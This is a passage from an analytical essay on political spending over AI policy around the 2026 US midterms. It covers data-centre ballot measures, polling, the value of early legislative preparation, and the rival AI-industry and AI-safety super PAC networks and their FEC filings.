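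Spending on the popular side of an issue can still achieve nothing. Leech and colleagues describe an attempt to repeal a 3 percent tax on telephone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal, no organised group opposed it, and the press covered it widely. In May 2000 the House passed the repeal with only two votes against. The Senate then ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

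Campaigns can also advertise a position that the public and the candidates already share. Democrats who led their 2026 advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to figures cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that campaigns in harder races were more likely to choose the message. If Reason is right, an extra dollar spent promoting an opinion that every candidate has adopted buys very little.

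A dollar may buy much more earlier, when people hold an opinion but have no way to act on it. In Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and residents worked with more than a dozen communities to draft measures restricting data centres. Voters there already disliked the projects, and the coalition gave them something to vote on.

### How much attention AI had in 2026

In the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other coverage, including The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. Either way, the 56 percent total appears to show that AI was a leading issue.

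Two polls taken in the weeks before the election found less concern about data centres than the exit poll suggests. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list of voter priorities. Data-centre construction finished one point above climate change, which was the lowest of 11 topics according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. A Reuters/Ipsos survey summarised in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) found more concern about data centres than Gallup did.

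| Poll | What people could say about the issue | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI is among the most important issues in my vote | 35% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | Limiting data-centre construction is very important or the most important issue | 42% |
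| NBC News exit poll, 3 November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

Most of the spread comes from how the polls ask the question. People who rate each issue separately can call ten of them important, while people who may name only one will usually choose the price of food over data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, 35 percent named AI, well below the 85 percent who named the economy and the 84 percent who named the cost of living.

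The surveys also count answers differently. The exit poll's 56 percent combines two levels of importance. The 23 percent who chose "crucial" is lower than Gallup's 30 percent for "extremely important", so the exit poll does not show more concern than the earlier surveys when only the strongest answers are counted.

The polls also asked about different subjects. AP-NORC asked about AI, Gallup about data centre construction, and Reuters/Ipsos about limiting that construction. Many people worry about data centres because of their electricity bills, and some of them will have chosen the cost of living when a poll offered it as an answer. Reason makes this point about the 3 percent figure, and adds that hardly anybody would have named data centres in 2024.

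Finally, the surveys reached different people at different times. AP-NORC interviewed adults, including some who did not vote, while an exit poll questions people who have just voted. A voter asked afterwards what mattered may pick a reason she heard in the campaign, even if it did not change her choice.

Politicians need to know how many voters would switch over the issue, and none of these polls measures that. A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 came closer. Among people who opposed a data centre in their community, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The link between opposing a data centre and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology. But people who had already decided to vote against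 the president's party may have then adopted the Democrats' view of data centres, so the survey cannot show that the issue changed votes.

Republican strategists believed that money bought less when the public was watching, at least in Ohio. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), an internal memo from the party's Senate campaign committee called data centres the "anchor hanging around [Senator Jon] Husted's neck". It warned that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere would avoid data centres. Husted lost, though Republicans did badly almost everywhere that night. The memo is better evidence for Culpepper's mechanism than any of the polls, because it records what politicians thought voters were watching.

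Voters' rankings of issues can change faster than campaign plans. Morgan and Ibsen note that in March 2014, only 13 percent of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. A few years later, Brexit dominated British politics. A donor who sets an AI budget two years in advance cannot know whether the public will be paying attention to AI when the money is spent.

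### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures are a more direct test of public attention, because voters decide the result themselves rather than through legislators. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November and backed some form of restriction in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

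Other counts differ slightly. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites 47 measures, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour, and two were still undecided. Trackers probably disagreed about what to include, and some published totals before every community had reported.

Few of the results were close. Sunbury, Ohio, banned large data centres with 79 percent of the vote, and Perry, also in Ohio, approved restrictions with 87 percent. In Piqua, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed the mayor, the vice mayor and another city commissioner, all of whom had approved a Meta project a year earlier. These results give local officials elsewhere a concrete reason to fear their voters more than a developer.

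The score of 40 out of 41 exaggerates public opposition, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have already organised. National surveys measure opinion better. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent opposed a data centre in their community and 21 percent supported one. TPM found 65 percent opposed, including 52 percent of Republicans. More than 500 local governments had approved moratoriums or bans before November, Truthout reports.

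Barry Blankenship, who led the opposition in Trenton, Ohio, said the results showed that organised residents "can beat money". The vote totals alone cannot establish that, because they don't include how much developers spent on each contest. But in 40 places the industry either spent too little to win or could not have won with any amount it was willing to spend.

### After the headline vote

Carrying out a popular decision attracts less attention than making it. Culpepper's example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán campaigned loudly on nationalism and immigration while his government kept making favourable arrangements with foreign manufacturers. Public anger fell on foreign banks, which faced heavy taxes, but left the manufacturers' arrangements mostly intact.

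Something similar happened with data centres in Texas. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott declared that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that produced them. The outcome depended on somebody checking the permits after the announcement, which takes a few salaried researchers rather than a television campaign.

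In Ohio, projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, WVXU reports. Any rule that applies only to future projects gives companies that expect a ban a reason to apply early. Some Kansas voters tried to keep later officials from undoing their decision. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026) describes a measure there that bans for ten years any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

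The larger difficulty for AI safety groups is that public attention is mostly on data centres. When TPM asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the effect on their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the companies behind it. A voter angry about water use may have no particular view on which AI failures a developer must report, or how much of a model an outside auditor may inspect.

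If Culpepper is right, industry money should therefore buy little in a fight over where to put a data centre. It should buy much more in a committee deciding how large a model must be before a safety law applies, because the companies have most of the technical knowledge and almost no voter will notice the number. Safety groups employ specialists too, which reduces the companies' advantage in that committee. But they cannot count on public anger there, even in a year when more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres mattered to their vote.

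## The case for spending before a crisis comes

Supporters of early spending argue that money spent during a crisis mostly puts to use the drafts, relationships and expertise that somebody paid for earlier. A bill takes months to draft, an official may take years to trust an adviser, and nobody can hire experts who have not yet learned the subject. A committee working out the details of an AI law also listens mostly to people it already knows. The lobbyist whom EOS Investors hired in 2020, for example, was useful because he had already worked for the right senator.

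The AI industry makes a similar argument. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that lawmakers should settle the rules "now and urgently" because the technology was still in its "early innings". Michael Beckel of Issue One, which wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, agreed that this spending has an effect, though he dislikes it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), he said that the spending shapes who is at the table when legislators write new laws.

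### What can be prepared

Model legislation is a bill that specialists write before any legislator has agreed to introduce it. Drafting it may take only a few months, but finding out what legislators and governors will accept takes longer and may involve a defeat. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, follow them, and pay for catastrophic harm if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

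A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that protects whistleblowers and makes companies publish their safety plans. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, describes it as essentially a subset of the first bill. He reports that some people doubt the failed attempt was worthwhile, because they think it mainly taught technology companies to organise against AI safety laws. Neyman leans towards thinking that the first bill's ideas survived and shaped later bills, including the New York law that Bores sponsored.

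Staff take longer to prepare. Neyman guessed that each additional career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million, assuming that a low two-digit percentage of fellows would enter the field because of their fellowship. At 15 percent, that is $75,000 to $150,000 per fellow, which is plausible for a year's salary and overheads. Earning a committee chair's trust takes several years, and this money covers only the first.

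Donors can also pay for regular contact between specialists and sitting members. Neyman rated this about half as valuable per dollar as a launch-day gift to Bores, but far more valuable than most other uses of charitable money. The table gives rough times for several kinds of preparation.

| What is prepared | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An idea becomes a federal bill | Consumer finance agency, 2007 to 2009 | Nearly 2 years |
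| A vetoed bill becomes a narrower law | SB 1047 to SB 53 | 1 year |
| A lobbyist earns a senator's trust | Michael Bopp and Susan Collins | About 7 years |
| A candidate reaches Congress | Bores, had he won | More than 14 months |
| A new agency takes up its powers | Consumer finance agency, 2010 to 2011 | 1 year |

These are single cases, and some preparation can overlap, but none would fit into the few weeks Congress took to approve the 2008 bank rescue.

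### The consumer finance agency

The idea for the US consumer finance agency came from Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard. In her summer 2007 essay *Unsafe at Any Rate*, she pointed out that nobody could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell mortgages with a one-in-five chance of ending in foreclosure. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that regulates toasters. She did not expect Congress to act quickly. The financial industry had given $133 million to national political campaigns over five years, and bills against abusive mortgages never got out of committee.

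Before publishing the essay, Warren had shared a working paper with a research group run by the Tobin Project, a non-profit, according to the Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009). John Edwards included the proposal in his platform for the 2008 presidential election, as Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet* notes. In November 2008, weeks after the bank rescue, Warren and Tyagi proposed the same idea in *Harper's Magazine* (*Protect Financial Consumers*, 2008). In March 2009, members of Congress introduced bills in both chambers to create the commission.

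Experts were still arguing about the design two months later. Katherine Porter, one of five people the Tobin Project asked to comment, thought the regulator should not be modeled on the one for toasters, because a loan can help one borrower and ruin another. She preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration, with lenders testing products and giving the regulator the results. Preparation had given Congress a well-known proposal and people who understood it, but the details were unsettled.

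The Obama administration then included an agency of its own design in its plan for financial reform. By August, according to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009), the original bills were in committee while the White House promoted its version. The House passed the wider reform on 11 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Creates Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2010) reports that negotiators dropped a $19 billion tax on banks after Senator Scott Brown indicated that he might not support the bill with the tax. The House approved the final text on 30 June 2010 and the Senate on 15 July, and President Obama signed it on 21 July.

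The law created a bureau inside the Federal Reserve instead of the separate commission Warren had proposed. The bureau took over its main powers on 21 July 2011 (CFPB, *Bureau milestones*, 2011), four years after the essay.

This example is good evidence for early work, but not for relying on early work alone. The finance industry and most Republicans in Congress fought the agency, and a new coalition of about 250 consumer, labour and civil rights groups campaigned for it while Congress was considering the bill. Warren also had a good idea which crisis was coming, since her essay already mentions the "recent meltdown in the subprime mortgage market".

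There is also a selection problem, because historians remember the essay that led to the bureau, but nobody has counted the essays that didn't become law. *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency* (2017), a hostile account in the Washington Free Beacon, reports Warren's remark at the bureau's 2011 launch that few ideas published in such journals become law.

The need for money also continued after the success in 2010. A 2025 budget law cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half, according to *Defend the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Consumer Federation of America advocacy document opposing the cut.

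### The Patriot Act

President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had sent Congress a draft about a week after the attacks, and it could work that quickly because many of the ideas were old.

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the anti-terrorism law it passed the following year. In 2000 the administration proposed that the rules for tracing telephone calls also cover the internet, but Congress did not pass that either. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 included versions of both proposals.

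The law's section on money laundering has a similar history. Senator Carl Levin and his investigators had spent years studying how foreign criminals used American banks. A bill on the subject died in 2000 in the Senate, where Phil Gramm, chair of the Banking Committee, opposed it. Levin introduced another in August 2001, and much of it became law that October.

Preparation worked here as its supporters claim, because opponents who had blocked these proposals for years could not stop them after the attacks. But the people who prepared them were mostly prosecutors and Senate staff on government salaries. The case therefore shows the value of having a draft ready, but it doesn't show that a donor could have achieved the same effect by paying for one. An outside group's draft would also have lacked the Justice Department's backing.

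After the September 11 attacks, civil liberties groups tried to restrain the Patriot Act. Congress set several of the law's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006.

### Helping allies who already hold office

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbying instead works as a "legislative subsidy", in which outside groups give their allies information and labour that a busy office cannot produce for itself.

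Suppose a representative's aide has ten hours a week for technology policy, and preparing an amendment on AI audits would take 40 hours. Without help, the aide would need a month and would have to drop all other technology work. If a group supplies draft text, a briefing and a count of likely votes that cut the work to ten hours, the representative can offer the amendment within a week. The help does not change her opinion, but without it she would have spent her time on another issue she cared about.

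The same help would be worth almost nothing to a representative who opposed audits. How much lobbying money can achieve in a crisis therefore depends on whether an ally is already in office and willing to lead.

Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014), in *Partners in Advocacy*, studied how causes acquire such leaders. They used the same 98 issues as the earlier Baumgartner research, which involved 2,221 participants, 41 percent of them government officials. The side with more high-ranking allies won 78 percent of the time, while the side with more contributions from political action committees won 50 percent of the time.

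They concluded that officials join a cause when its supporters are strong as a group and other prominent officials already back it. The wealth of any one lobbying organisation made little difference. Half of the organisations spent less than $60,000, though one side spent a combined $41 million. One lobbyist on an electricity bill described spending "untold hours in one little conference room in Kennedy's office" with congressional staff.

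Officials were also less willing to lead when an issue attracted heavy news coverage or became very partisan. If this holds for AI, advocates will find it easier to recruit a champion before an incident than after one. But Mahoney and Baumgartner did not record the order in which people joined each issue, so lobbyists may sometimes have followed officials who were already leading. They concluded from their interviews, however, that the lobbyists usually came first.

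### What donors expect from early gifts

Donors who care about AI safety have applied similar reasoning to elections. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman argued that early gifts matter mainly because a strong start attracts endorsements, and that a large first total might also deter rivals from running. Neyman estimated that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 later in 2025. A gift on 31 December 2025 would also be worth much more than one on 1 January, because it would count in the campaign's first quarterly report, which the press and potential endorsers use to judge the campaign.

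By April 2026, most of that advantage had gone. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* explains why a point now cost about four times as much. Neyman's earlier multiplier of 2.5 for showing strength no longer applied, and outside groups had spent so much that he cut his estimate of another dollar's effect by a further factor of about 2.5. A closer race raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. On these figures, other people's spending reduced the value of a late gift about as much as missing the deadline did.

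Neyman's essay on Wiener is more useful on timing, because it compares giving immediately with waiting for a better opportunity. Wiener announced his campaign for a San Francisco seat in Congress on 22 October 2025, before the incumbent, Nancy Pelosi, had said whether she would retire. Neyman estimated a 60 percent chance that she would, and gave Wiener a 45 percent chance of winning if she did and a 10 percent chance if she didn't.

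The table shows each effect as a share of the value of a launch-day gift to Bores. On the same scale, c is the value of whatever else the donor would do with the money if Pelosi stayed.

| Effect | Give at once | Wait, and give only if Pelosi retires |
|---|---|---|
| Raises Wiener's chance of winning | 58% | 38% |
| Makes Pelosi more likely to retire | 6% | 0% |
| Strengthens Wiener's ties with safety advocates | 11% | 8% |
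| Frees the money for another use | 0% | 40% × c |
| Total | 75% | 46% + 40% × c |

The 58 percent figure assumes that a dollar given to Wiener would go 90 percent as far as one given to Bores if Pelosi retired and 30 percent as far if she stayed, and that Wiener in Congress would be worth 87.5 percent as much as Bores. Waiting beats giving immediately only if c is above about 0.72, and if c is above about 0.77 the donor should not give to Wiener at all, so waiting is best only in the narrow range between.

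Pelosi announced her retirement about two weeks later. Neyman had assumed that a prompt announcement would make a later gift only about 10 percent worse, so by his estimate donors who waited lost little. He later said he had left out the downside of Wiener leaving the state senate, where he was already passing AI laws.

Some people in the industry gave early. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to federal filings cited in Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

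The evidence that early money works so well is thin. Neyman based his multipliers on conversations with political operatives. Dickens used a range of 1.33 to 3 instead of Neyman's factor of two, and called that input "completely made up". Carrick Flynn, a candidate who cared about pandemic preparedness, lost his 2022 Oregon primary despite about $13 million of support. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* quotes a commenter who says political scientists are generally sceptical about how much donations achieve.

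One of Flynn's donors concluded in *Coming Around to Political Donations* that candidates who have already won a local election are a safer choice. He gave to Bores partly for that reason, and Bores lost his primary in June 2026.

An ally who wins an election may still be unable to pass much. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* points out that Bores's own state law ended up much weaker than the version he fought for.

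### Preparing for the wrong crisis

A law written for one generation of technology may not cover the next. Warren made this complaint about the lending laws of the 1970s, which specified details as small as typeface size and trapped regulation "like a fly in amber". The laws hindered better disclosure and did not address newer kinds of credit card charges.

AI rules can go out of date faster when AI progress is fast. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, a model as capable as one that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years, well below that threshold. The FRONTIER Act's co-author was rewriting it five months after its introduction.

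Warren's solution was to give an agency the power to revise the rules. This keeps a prepared proposal useful for longer, but makes its effect depend on who runs the agency. The Consumer Federation of America says the bureau she inspired has since rolled back protections against discrimination in lending.

Nobody knows which policy window will open. Suppose a usable window has a 50 percent chance of opening before AI has advanced too far, and a particular draft has a 40 percent chance of suiting the crisis that opens it. The draft then has a 20 percent chance of being useful. A donor can improve those odds by paying for several drafts, which cost little compared with television advertising. The Patriot Act also suggests that a proposal need not match the crisis exactly, since many of its powers began as requests for ordinary criminal investigations. But a law that only loosely fits the crisis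 may do little to prevent another one.

Skilled staff and trusted advisers are a better hedge against this uncertainty than draft bills, because someone who understands AI agents and knows the committee can help with both a hacking incident in July and a chip-smuggling scandal in October. But such people take the longest to prepare, and fast AI progress leaves less time for that. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, a fellow who starts in January 2027 will have less than a year in the job before then. A donor who expects that outcome has more reason to pay for draft bills and help to legislators already in office, while one who expects it to take another decade has time to train people.

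## The rival AI spending networks formed in 2025

The AI investors who entered politics together in August 2025 put most of their visible money into elections rather than drafting bills or training staff. They copied an approach the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections. AI safety donors responded within months by building a similarly designed rival network.

### The crypto industry's Fairshake

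Crypto companies fund Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge describes its method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and spending generously on allies or possible allies in both parties. In 2024 the network spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senate Banking Committee chair Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost, though Brown was a Democrat in a state Donald Trump carried by 11 points.

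Punishing one politician can influence others. Suppose a group spends $10 million to defeat a legislator who favours strict AI rules, and 40 colleagues each become 5 percentage points less likely to vote for those rules because they fear the same treatment. The rules lose two expected votes among the colleagues, compared with one from the defeated legislator. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the threat may be worth more than the victory. The threat works only while the colleagues believe the group can afford to do it again, so the group has a reason to announce a large total and keep much of it unspent.

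Fairshake supports Republicans through one committee, Defend American Jobs, and Democrats through another, Protect Progress, so a Republican never has to accept help from a committee that also supports Democrats. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit, more than the two AI networks combined. Defend American Jobs spent $72.5 million on general-election races that had a declared winner by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses campaign finance reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

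### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began as a group of super PACs and non-profits that expected to raise $100 million from AI executives and investors, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake and had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, had been a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and ran a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

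The network is divided by party in the same way as Fairshake. A lead committee raises most of the money, Think Big backs Democrats, and American Mission backs Republicans. The network also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, which can campaign on policy without naming its donors.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the lead committee's filing for 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions, all from four people except for $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each through their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $12.5 million each. Two other donors gave directly to the party committees, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale,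 a co-founder of Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission.

The lead committee mainly funds other committees. By 14 October 2026 it had raised about $76 million and paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. It had reported no election advertising of its own. Adding its payments to the other committees' advertising spending counts the same money twice.

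The Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint alleging that American Mission and Think Big sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, as Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg. Bot Mutiny puts the amount at more than $30 million. If the allegation is right, the filings show which candidates the money helped but not which firms did the work.

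Another super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in the final weeks of the campaign. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe it as closely linked to Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that it spent $2.51 million, all in support of Darline Graham, the Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. As of 1 December, the tracker's fundraising figures for the committee ran only to 30 September, when it had reported raising nothing, so voters could not tell from them who had funded the spending.

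### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs tied to it. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First PAC works with both.

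Putting a non-profit at the top makes the original donors harder to identify. Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The super PAC has to report that transfer, but the non-profit does not have to disclose who gave it the money.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* says this lack of donor disclosure is especially striking compared with Leading the Future, whose main donors are public. That is a fair criticism of a group that campaigns for transparency in AI, although Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors either.

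The largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), Anthropic said both gifts were "exclusively to support Public First Action's public education and policy mission" and could not be used to influence any election. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is therefore misleading.

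The restriction may still matter less than it appears. If Public First Action had already planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift would let it move that money to elections. The gift would free less money if it had planned to spend less on public education, and none if it had planned to spend nothing. Nobody outside the organisation can tell how much it had planned to spend.

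The super PACs do name some individual donors. Anthropic employees gave about $3.15 million in May and June 2026, as the Bores primary approached, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in Molly White's tracker of political spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and three of his staff, Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec and Jan Leike, gave about $1.9 million combined.

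Leading the Future also spread its money across more candidates than Public First did. It backed 48 congressional candidates, many of them in safe seats and without much of a record on AI, while Public First backed 17, according to NDTV Profit. Of the $23.3 million that Public First's super PACs spent, 56 percent supported Bores, according to Citation Needed's figures. Spreading money widely gains a network some goodwill in many offices. Concentrating it may show politicians that the network will defend an ally under attack, but the network has more to lose if that ally is defeated.

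### Guardrails Alliance and Meta

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers. It wants strong AI safety rules and protection for workers, and it opposes what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. At its launch on 18 June 2026 it had $5 million, mainly from individual technology workers and labour unions, and hoped to raise $15 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (Miller, 2026). Axios reported that its FEC filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash twelve days after the launch. The rest may have been promised but not yet paid, already spent or held by another organisation.

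Two summaries of the same TechCrunch article differ on how much the group then spent. UA.News reports a total of more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $1 million against each of them. Both figures are well above the cash in the June filing, so most of the money must have arrived later or from elsewhere.

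Meta has its own committees, which Axios lists as American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future PAC and Making Our Tomorrow PAC. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta's groups up to 22 June 2026, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future and $18.9 million by Public First.

That comparison probably understates Meta's influence on the decisions it cares about. One Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune. Meta has data-centre campuses in Texas, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have listed data centres among their priorities for the 2027 session. State candidates generally report to state agencies, so a count of FEC filings can miss such spending.

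### What the groups claimed and what they filed

The networks' own totals are much larger than the ones their committees report. Some of the gap is legitimate, because a non-profit's money need not appear in an FEC filing. The table compares the two sets of totals.

| Group and measure | What the group said | What FEC filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million in the lead committee, or about $51.1 million with its two party committees |
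| Leading the Future, cash at the end of 2025 | $70 million | About $49.7 million in the three committees |
| Leading the Future, raised in total | More than $140 million by April 2026 | About $76 million in the lead committee by 14 October 2026 |
| Public First, raised in total | More than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift | At least $12.9 million in its three super PACs |
| Public First, spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | $23.3 million in its super PACs' primary spending |
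| Guardrails Alliance, money at launch | $5 million | Nearly $400,000 in cash on 30 June 2026 |

Leading the Future's total of $125 million raised in 2025 probably included pledges. If the network had received all of that money and still held $70 million at the end of December, it must have spent about $55 million. Its three committees had spent only about $1.4 million outside the network. The non-profit could have spent the rest, but that seems less likely.

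NOTUS reported that the lead committee had given $5 million to Build American AI and $5 million to each party committee. The filing does not support this, since it lists $10 million in payments to other committees and only $500,000 in other donations.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network later announced it had raised more than $140 million, while NDTV Profit describes that money as committed. Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. The network spent at least $54 million on the midterms, a figure that is less than two fifths of its announced total. The announcement can still frighten legislators who don't know how much of the money will arrive.

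Even the $54 million is hard to reconstruct. UA.News reports $27.38 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries, and Bot Mutiny reports $7.4 million for general-election races up to 26 October. The remaining $19 million or so may include the final week, state races and the non-profit's advertising.

The primary figures are more reliable because different counts agree. Citation Needed's $23.3 million for Public First and the $27.38 million for Leading the Future add up to $50.7 million, which matches The Intercept's total.

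Public First's claims are harder to check. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports the group's fundraising claim, which covers the non-profit as well as the super PACs. Citation Needed lists $12.9 million raised by the three super PACs but $23.3 million spent, so its record of their income is incomplete. The $63 million is also Public First's own number. Part of the difference between that and the $23.3 million may be the non-profit's issue advocacy, and some is money that went to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener.

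### What each side says it wants

Leading the Future says it will support candidates in either party who favour a "national regulatory framework for AI". Moffatt and Vlasto have said that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's argument that 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, has the same aim.

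NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can replace every state rule on a subject or set a federal floor that overrides only weaker state rules. Leading the Future's preference for a single standard suggests that it wants full replacement, though the group does not oppose every AI law. It supported New York's after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it, while still spending against Bores.

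Public First Action's priorities include preserving states' authority over AI and protecting whistleblowers who "expose dangerous activity by AI companies", according to The Texas Tribune. It also wants companies building advanced AI to tell lawmakers and other authorities in advance what they are doing. Carson says the group will protect politicians who face industry spending, promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Stewart emphasises protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology away from China, which may appeal more to Republicans.

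Carson has said that preemption could be acceptable if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The two networks therefore disagree more about how strong federal rules would have to be before they override state laws than about whether they should ever do so.

The candidates these networks support don't always share their positions. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Republican in Texas. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and looked forward to turning the White House's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override burdensome state AI laws, while Mealer's supporters at Public First want to preserve state authority.

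### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate. It called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was praise for his support of technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf in the primary.

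Another of the committee's advertisements said that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. Most advertisements from AI-funded super PACs in Texas did not mention AI. The groups' names don't mention it either, so a voter would struggle to guess that Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values and American Mission were all spending money because of AI.

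Other single-issue groups do the same. The Intercept's *We Tracked the Front Groups Fueling the 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes the Center for Democratic Priorities, a new Delaware group that bought $5 million in television time for the candidate preferred by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. The group did not say who had paid, but researchers found that it had used the same consulting firm as an AIPAC-affiliated super PAC.

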